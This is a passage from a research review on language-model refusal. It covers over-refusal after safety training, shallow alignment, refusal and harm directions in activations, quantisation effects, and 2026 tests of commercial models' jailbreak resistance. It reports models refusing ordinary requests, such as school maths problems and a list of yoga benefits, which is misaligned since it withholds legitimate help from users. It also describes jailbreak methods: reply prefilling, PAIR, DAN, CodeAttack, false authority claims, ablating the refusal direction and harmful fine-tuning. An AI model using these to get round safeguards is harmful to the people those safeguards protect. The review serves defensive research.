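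The usual remedy is to mix in harmless instructions, but the choice of instructions matters. With about 22,000 general-purpose instructions in the mixture, the model still refused 96% of school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned prompts, it refused 1%. Even with these matched examples, the model refused 59% of a set of borderline requests, down from nearly 100%, and attack success on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Still, the matched examples did more good than a generic set about 90 times as large, which supports using look-alikes for the repair.

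Reasoning models show the same pattern. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model from the DeepSeek-R1 family for safety, and its average rate of false refusals on three test sets rose from 1.7% to 74.3%. They found that such models associate refusal with sensitive words and with the formatting markers around a user's message. A version trained on example answers resisted 99% of the attacks in one test, but only 78% after the researchers removed the markers.

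The repair addresses each habit separately. It adds new harmless prompts containing the words that most affect a refusal, and a second training term that makes the model give the same safe reply when the markers are hidden. With both, false refusals fell to 31.0%. The rate was 70.0% without the harmless prompts and 28.7% without the second term, but removing that term made the model depend far more on the markers. Training a model to be stable when the format changes evidently does little to make it sensitive to intent, which needs its own examples.

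In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained explicitly for stability by teaching a model to reply to the framed request w(h) as it had replied to the bare request h. They used only pairs in which the model had refused h and answered w(h). Attack success against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered substantially fewer harmless prompts that looked harmful. Every training target was a refusal, so a model that refused all framed requests would have met the objective perfectly. The researchers deliberately left out harmless examples to compare methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would help.

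Another variant trained the model to have similar internal activations on the two prompts, rather than similar outputs. It did not significantly increase refusals of harmless requests, but attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time on average across two test sets, compared with 5.7% for the version trained on outputs.

### Measuring over-refusal

Ordinary capability tests can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes two defences that caused refusals on fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions on average. The same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' collection of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. XSTest provides little information about refusals of long role-play prompts, and neither kind of test replaces a count of refusals on everyday requests.

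The refusal rate also depends heavily on the subject and the framing. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time, though there were only 12 of them, each tried five times. Across the whole test, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time under the standard framing and 86.7% under one of four alternatives. A single refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to which model is more cautious.

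### Training on the model's current replies

In most of these experiments the model imitates answers prepared before training began. On-policy training instead has the model write a reply at each step and corrects that reply. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared the two approaches on pairs like those of Irpan and colleagues. Both stopped nearly all fixed jailbreaks. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each model, which broke undefended models on 97% of requests. It succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests against two Qwen3 models trained on prepared answers, and on 0% and 1% after on-policy training. (These figures conflict with the paper's abstract, which gives the older method a lower average defence rate of 87%.)

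On a third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods resisted attacks about equally well, but training on prepared answers caused many more needless refusals. It also lowered the model's accuracy on three capability tests to below 10%, while on-policy training preserved much of the model's ability.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use a frozen copy of the model as its own teacher. Their method, OPSA, gives the copy an extra instruction c, which urges refusal for harmful requests and helpfulness for harmless ones. The model in training sees only the request q and writes a reply y. In its basic form, training then reduces

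sum over t of D( teacher's next-token probabilities given c, q and y₁…yₜ₋₁ ‖ student's next-token probabilities given q and y₁…yₜ₋₁ ),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Most of the correction falls on the first few tokens, where the model commits itself to helping or refusing. The instruction has to work, so the researchers tried 30 candidates on the frozen model and chose the one that turned the most unsafe answers into safe ones.

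The table compares OPSA with ThinkSafe, a method in which the model imitates safe answers it wrote in advance. It shows the share of 159 harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B: original | ThinkSafe | OPSA | R1-Distill-8B: original | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 21.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 15.1% | 1.3% |
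| Persuasive rewrites | 39.0% | 14.5% | 8.8% | 59.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 13.8% | 15.7% | 57.2% | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| Human-written templates | 100% | 90.6% | 61.6% | 100% | 98.1% | 98.7% |

OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe is clearest when the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's response, where it did better on all five models in the study. This fits with training making most of its corrections near the start of the response. Against PAIR, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

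Human-written templates broke OPSA's version of Qwen3-8B on 98 requests, compared with 144 for ThinkSafe, but only 0.7% of individual attempts against OPSA succeeded. An average over attempts would make this model look almost immune, even though someone who tried every template could get harmful help on most of the requests.

OPSA's effect on harmless requests was also mixed. Qwen3-8B refused 0.5% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts before training, 14.9% after ThinkSafe and 11.3% after OPSA. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% after OPSA and 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

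### Losing the gains through ordinary training

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a finished model for their own tasks, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) uses its title term for cases where models trained on mathematics or code reason their way out of refusing.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model and Mistral 7B on two collections of about 14,600 harmless instructions and answers. Both models then complied with many more unsafe requests from a set of 440. Compliance rose much less when the Llama model was trained on its own answers to the same questions, so the new content seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

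The size of the loss was hard to measure. Five training runs differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through one collection, the Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. Even repeated tests of a single trained model gave different scores. A researcher who ran each experiment once could easily mistake a chance result for a successful defence.

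It is also unclear how much safety training these models had to begin with. Fraser and colleagues call both of them instruction-tuned, but the links in the paper lead to the base versions. Base models often fail to carry out any kind of request, so part of the rise in compliance may come from learning to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a finished chat model, became less compliant with unsafe requests after the same kind of training, though the researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during fine-tuning.

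In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a follow-up from the same institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained chat versions of four models on five harmless datasets and found no uniform loss of safety. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and recovered later, and only the smallest model ended up more harmful on average. The result could also depend on the test used. After training on mathematics problems, Llama 8B was safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

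Some of the apparent harm came from judging errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen 4B often answered unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these letters as unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to as much as 48.7%.

The choice of test also matters for the control models of Gupta and colleagues, which were trained only on harmless prompts and the models' own answers. For the 3B model, attack success fell from 20.1% to 11.8% on WildJailbreak but rose from 8.0% to 10.6% on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. Training on twice as many harmless prompts raised the ClearHarm rate to 16.6%.

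## Inside the model: how refusal is computed and how little disturbs it

OPSA made most of its corrections in the first few tokens of the reply, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation that fits both findings. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety fine-tuning mainly changes how a reply begins, which they call shallow safety alignment.

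### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi and colleagues compared safety-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and gave both versions of each model the same answers to read. For a request x and a harmful answer y, they calculated at each position k

D( tuned model's next-token probabilities given x and y₁…yₖ₋₁ ‖ base model's next-token probabilities given the same text ),

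where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in OPSA. The divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model predicts the rest of it much as the base model does.

Such a model can still look safe, because

P(harmful answer | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of the answer | x, first token).

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor stays high, so the model is likely to give a harmful answer if anything gets it past the first token.

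Base models usually continue a refusal once a reply begins with one. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Fine-tuning therefore needs to do little more than make the model begin with a refusal, and Llama 2 Chat began 96% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

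As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training the model to recover from a harmful start. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama 2 Chat to refuse immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included harmless instructions paired with its own earlier replies. The table shows attack success rates.

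| Test | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

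The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Suffixes remained the most successful of these attacks, working on nearly a fifth of requests. Some of the improvement against suffixes may come from the ordinary refusals that made up half of the safety training.

Shallow alignment would also explain why fine-tuning undoes refusals so quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues used a training loss that held the first five tokens close to the original model, the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained the model on harmless dialogue summaries, the same loss kept the rate at 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model's summaries were almost as good.

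Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training concentrates on the opening of a refusal. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, it learns less from tokens it already predicts well. A base model rarely opens with a refusal, so the first tokens produce large corrections. Once the refusal has begun, the model predicts the rest fairly well and learns less from it. Their proof assumes that the probabilities of these later tokens approach 1, but the base models they measured gave them a probability of around 0.5, so the model must still learn something from the later part of a refusal.

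They also found that depth is only part of the problem, because a short harmful passage inserted in the middle of a refusal can make the rest of the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. Their remedy, which resembles adversarial training, tries several random insertions, picks the most damaging one, and trains the model to return to its refusal.

### One direction for refusal, another for harm

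Other researchers have looked for refusal in the activations that pass between a model's layers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and calculated

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

The result, r, is a list of numbers the same length as the activation, and can be pictured as an arrow pointing from "harmless" towards "harmful". The researchers calculated r at many layers and token positions and kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

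Removing this one direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly affected other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points, though scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

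The direction isn't the only thing that can produce a refusal. After it was removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% when it had its usual one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) challenges the single-direction account more generally and computes separate directions for different sets of requests.

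Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study an optimised suffix. Across 128 harmful requests to a small Qwen model, the suffix reduced the refusal signal to about its level on harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the signal normally attend to the request, but with the optimised suffix they attended mainly to the suffix. The experiment covered only one optimised suffix on one model, so other suffixes may work differently.

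The name "refusal direction" is partly a guess. The two sets of requests differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that r might represent harm or danger instead. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by including harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. The model seems to compute harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later.

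Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues appended a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

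The second half of this result is weaker than the first. In the comments on the LessWrong post about the paper, a reader questioned whether "No" counts as a refusal here, since the model is answering the question. The authors replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to elicit whichever tokens express refusal in context. If so, it would push the model towards "No" whether or not the model's judgement of harm had changed. That explanation doesn't cover the switch to "Certainly", which is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does something different.

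If the harm and refusal signals are separate, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal signal and leave the harm signal intact. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found this for some jailbreaks. A detector that reads the harm signal inside Qwen2 caught 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. The harm signal also stayed largely unchanged after they retrained models to accept harmful requests.

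Other jailbreaks do seem to hide the harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most of the models it tested. Poems and distracting tasks lowered it most but weren't the most successful attacks, so a weaker harm signal can't be the whole explanation. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a LessWrong post, gives another reason for caution, finding that different kinds of harm don't share one direction and that such directions can reflect vocabulary or sentence structure instead of meaning.

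### Recognising harm while writing it

*HARC* tracks the two signals from the prompt into the reply in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three successful attacks: DAN, a well-known role-play template; PAIR; and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | present | suppressed | strong |
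| PAIR | suppressed | present | strong |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed | weak |

DAN's pattern is consistent with competing objectives, since the model detects the harm but does not refuse. With PAIR, the harm signal is missing from the prompt and appears only once the model is writing the harmful answer. By then the model has already started answering, and shallow alignment gives it little tendency to stop.

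The simplest account of refusal doesn't easily explain PAIR's result. The refusal signal was active in prompts that the model still answered, so it can't be enough to cause a refusal. Saying that the model "recognises" harmful text may also claim too much. The harm signal in replies comes from contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, so a high value shows that the model's activations distinguish the two kinds of text. They might do so by subject or vocabulary, without any judgement that the text is dangerous.

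HARC, the training method that gives the paper its name, tries to make the two signals occur together. Let a be the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and b the cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On a harmful prompt, training reduces

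max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b),

which is zero once both similarities reach a chosen margin m. On a harmless prompt it reduces max(0, a) + max(0, b), so neither signal should be active. The same terms apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two further terms teach explicit refusals and keep the model's replies to harmless prompts close to the original.

The table compares HARC with ordinary training on refusals using the same data. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last two are refusals of harmless prompts.

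| Model | Training | PAIR | Persuasive rewrites | DeepInception | CodeAttack | XSTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| | refusal examples | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| | HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| | refusal examples | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
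| | HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

DeepInception hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. HARC sharply reduced the success of three of the four attacks, and general ability stayed about the same. Training on refusal examples alone worked about as well against PAIR, but it also made both models refuse far more harmless prompts. HARC avoided this problem on these two tests, though XSTest provides little evidence about harmless role-play prompts. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from linking the two signals, because ordinary refusal training also lacked the term that keeps harmless replies close to the originals.

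CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to defend against. HARC strengthens signals already present, and CodeAttack produces almost none. The same training reduced CodeAttack's success on the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 68.8% to 24.2%. None of these attacks was designed with knowledge of the defence. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

### Rounding and noise

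Refusals can also weaken without a change to the prompt or any retraining. Engineers often quantise a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Aligned but Fragile* measured the effect of quantisation on Llama 3 8B and compared it with the effect of adding random noise to the weights or activations. These tests are diagnostic, and an ordinary chat user couldn't run them.

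The table is sorted by accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The last three columns give the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply, as measured by HarmBench's judge model, by Llama Guard 3, and by a search for stock refusal phrases.

| Disturbance | Task accuracy | Perplexity | HarmBench judge | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
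|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Activation noise, weakest | 65.0% | 9.6 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Weight noise, weakest | 64.9% | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, strongest | 59.9% | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 10% of normal spread | 56.9% | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
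| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Activation noise, strongest | 51.8% | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every disturbance increased harmful replies, but most also reduced the model's general ability. Two very different disturbances, 10% activation noise and 4-bit weights with 4-bit activations, both left task accuracy at about 56%, and their harmful-reply rates were almost identical under either judge model. This suggests that refusal mostly declines along with the model's other abilities. Under the strongest noise, the two judge models' rates differed by 39 points, perhaps because many replies no longer contained a refusal but were too garbled to be useful.

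The exception is storing only the weights in 4 bits, which roughly doubled the rate of harmful replies while lowering task accuracy by just 2.5 points. The weakest noise lowered accuracy by about as much but raised that rate much less.

As a remedy, *Aligned but Fragile* adds a short training stage that measures the safety loss at randomly disturbed weights and moves the model towards weights where the loss stays low. Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. With 4-bit weights and activations, that training lowered the Llama Guard rate from 37.0% to 25.0%, and the extra stage lowered it to 17.7%. In the other disturbed settings reported for the full method, the extra stage changed each rate by less than four points.

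A more careful experiment found that 4-bit rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small chat models. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B went on to give harmful content for 18.0% of requests before rounding and 24.2% after. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change on that test, but its compliance with 400 new jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at spotting harm. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

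Kaya then made six random changes, each equal in size to the rounding error, to the weights of each of the two affected models. Individual changes moved compliance by up to about seven points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated effect, and doubling the error roughly doubled the effect. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding rather than from a general tendency to stop refusing when something disturbs the weights. The noise in *Aligned but Fragile* did consistently increase harmful replies, but that paper used a different model, and even its weakest weight noise noticeably damaged general performance.

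General performance is a poor guide to such shifts. Adding half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B barely changed its predictions of ordinary replies but reduced its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 percentage points. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that compressing a model's stored record of the conversation so far can cause sudden losses of refusal that don't show up in perplexity. Across 11 models, these losses began at precisions ranging from 6 bits down to 2 bits. Compression doesn't have to weaken safety, though. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the quantisation itself to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened.

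### Shifting one layer at a time

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether shifts in a single layer's activations could stop a model refusing. They added random numbers to one layer while the model wrote its reply, then repeated the test for every layer with 100 harmful requests. To measure the effect, they calculated

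−[ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ],

where y is the model's original refusal. The value rises as that refusal becomes less likely. It did rise, but any strong disturbance would make a model's original wording less likely, including its answer to a harmless question.

At the most vulnerable layer, the random shift produced harmful replies to 45% of requests with Qwen2.5 7B and 41% with Llama 3.1 8B. The rates rose to 89% and 96% when a request was counted if a shift at any layer succeeded, but this allows about 30 attempts per request, much like the repeated attempts with random typos. Shifts calculated to favour a harmful reply succeeded on 74% and 82% of requests at the most vulnerable layer.

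Gu and colleagues call these shifts minor, but the vector they add is exactly as long as the activation it disturbs, because their formula gives the random numbers the same mean and spread as the activation. On the previous table's scale, the noise level would be about 100% instead of 10%, although it affects only one layer.

One proposed remedy, layer-wise adversarial patch training, disturbs the most vulnerable layers during 20 training steps and teaches the model to give its original reply anyway. The method then blends the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability. On held-out examples, the attack success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60% to 28% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 36% to 13% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by one to four points. The main test used the same kind of shift as the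 training, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks that users could type.

### Does fragile mean superficial?

Gu and colleagues infer that current training teaches refusal as surface behaviour without changing the model's internal representations enough. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the shifts were large, and random shifts of that size might disrupt many other behaviours too. Qi and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared tuned and base models and found the difference concentrated in the opening tokens, and training on recoveries helped as expected from their account.

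The refusal direction is more ambiguous, because a model could assess a request in detail and still pass the result through a single direction that is easy to remove. The separate harm signal suggests that something like this happens, at least for some jailbreaks. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found a similar gap with prompts that questioned a proposition and then reaffirmed it. In 13 selected cases the model refused the original proposition but not the reaffirmed one, and restoring the internal difference between the two brought back the refusal in 12. In such cases the weak point is the connection between recognising harm and refusing, which HARC tries to strengthen.

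Refusals may also look fragile because they are all-or-nothing. A slight shift in a model's activations might change a few words of an essay unnoticed, but it can reverse the outcome when the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply. Kaya found that even 8-bit rounding, which barely affects a model's predictions, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts while leaving the overall rate about the same. Kaya also cites a study of 16 models by Wu and colleagues, in which quantisation narrowed the margins of many decisions, some kinds more than others. To show that refusal is unusually fragile, researchers would have to compare it with harmless decisions that are just as finely balanced. Average task accuracy isn't a suitable comparison because it includes many easy questions.

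## Deployed models and their safeguards under test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who study activations or rounding errors run a bare model on their own computers. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic reach a model only through the company's system, which can include guard models or other filters for prompts and replies. When outside testers attacked such commercial systems in 2025 and 2026, some systems broke almost at once and others resisted more than a thousand attacks.

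### The price of a reliable jailbreak

In July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were cyberattacks, chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, and explosive threats. Someone with a universal jailbreak can reuse it for each step of a plan instead of finding a new one for every question.

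Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself, for example inside a fictional document. The rest add something to it, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team tested 1,000 that a program picked at random and 500 that an experienced tester put together.

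To save money, they tested each attack in three stages. It had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of the full set of 72. The first stage discards few good attacks, since an attack that succeeds on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
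|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In simplified form, the price is

cost of testing one attack / share of attacks that work.

About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone.

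The price can only be a lower bound for the two models that withstood the attacks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share that work could be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is a sixteenth of Grok's share, but the price is about 240 times Grok's, so the rest of the gap must come from other parts of the calculation, presumably including what each company charges for using its model. An expensive model could therefore look harder to break than a cheap one with equally good safeguards. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost change the prices but not the ranking, and the counts of jailbreaks are consistent with that ranking.

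The expert barely needed to search, since 77% of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok that weren't tailored to any particular model. Random and expert attacks also tended to do best on the same combinations of domain and vulnerable model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks more effectively, rather than finding new ones.

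The testers used the same attacks, requests and judges for all four models. They ran the models through each company's programming interface, gave them no software tools and never adjusted an attack in response to a reply. Two settings differed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level in the first stage, while the other two ran at their highest. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two models that resisted the attacks at a disadvantage. Gemini also had a much shorter reply limit, but this may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of its replies.

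### What it means that two models held

None of the 1,500 attacks worked on three quarters of the requests in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models could still have failed on many individual requests. An attack that worked on 40% of biological requests would probably have been dropped at the first stage, and it would not have counted in the final result even if it had got through. Fable 5 did give a few harmful replies in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*.

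The scoring was also strict. GPT-5.4-mini rated each reply for compliance, for relevance and for how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and a success had to pass on all three. Timm and colleagues checked these verdicts against human labels for 600 replies to earlier tests. The judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that people considered failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If an attack truly works on a share s of requests, its recorded success rate is therefore about

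0.764s + 0.023(1 − s).

For this to reach the official threshold of 75%, s has to be about 98%, so an attack may have needed to work nearly every time. This assumes that the judge is as likely to miss a success by one of the best attacks as by any other. It may miss fewer of the best attacks' successes, because those attacks could produce more obviously harmful replies. Still, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and one or more of the counts of zero could be too.

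More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target, including GCG. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The $14,000 is therefore the least an attacker would probably spend on a random search with FAR.AI's software. A government or a well-funded group could afford far more, and the test does not show what it would find. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model the institute had tested could be jailbroken, though those were earlier models.

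### Filters around the model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, did far worse in an earlier FAR.AI test. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) first sent it direct requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every one. They then tried three simple attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
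|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already public on social media | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

A public jailbreak written for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on the new version without changes. Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across domains, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Like Literalist, the new version would have had a perfect score on a test that used only plain requests.

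Struppek and colleagues ran every attack through DeepSeek's official service, where DeepSeek could put filters around the model. Any filters it had did not stop these attacks. A developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, as the researchers stress, but that problem doesn't explain this result.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best systems to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. In a July 2026 document, Anthropic describes the layers that protect Claude Fable 5 against misuse for cyberattacks. The main layer is a set of guard models, which Anthropic calls classifiers. The others are the model's safety training, access controls, and monitoring of past use.

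Anthropic trains these classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, which security professionals also do in their ordinary work. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Many get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction.
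- Benign uses, such as debugging, which they should allow.

The blocked part of the low-risk category is part of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so some harmless requests are blocked. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that it would cause more false alarms. Some of Fable 5's resistance therefore comes with over-refusal, which FAR.AI's test could not measure because it used only harmful requests. A newer index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), covers both resistance and over-refusal by combining refusals under adversarial techniques with answers to harmless requests.

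The evidence that filters made the difference is indirect. FAR.AI's testers could see that an attack had failed but not which layer had stopped it, and the four companies also train their models differently. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* gives more direct evidence, tracing half of the refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to a filter on incoming prompts. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, as one would expect if filters matter. He reports that a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance and credits the improvements to engineering effort.

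The safety formula changes once filters surround the model. Let A(x) be 1 if the input filter lets the prompt x through, and C(x, y) be 1 if the output filter lets through the reply y. The customer receives

S(x) = g(x) if A(x) = 1 and C(x, g(x)) = 1, and a refusal otherwise.

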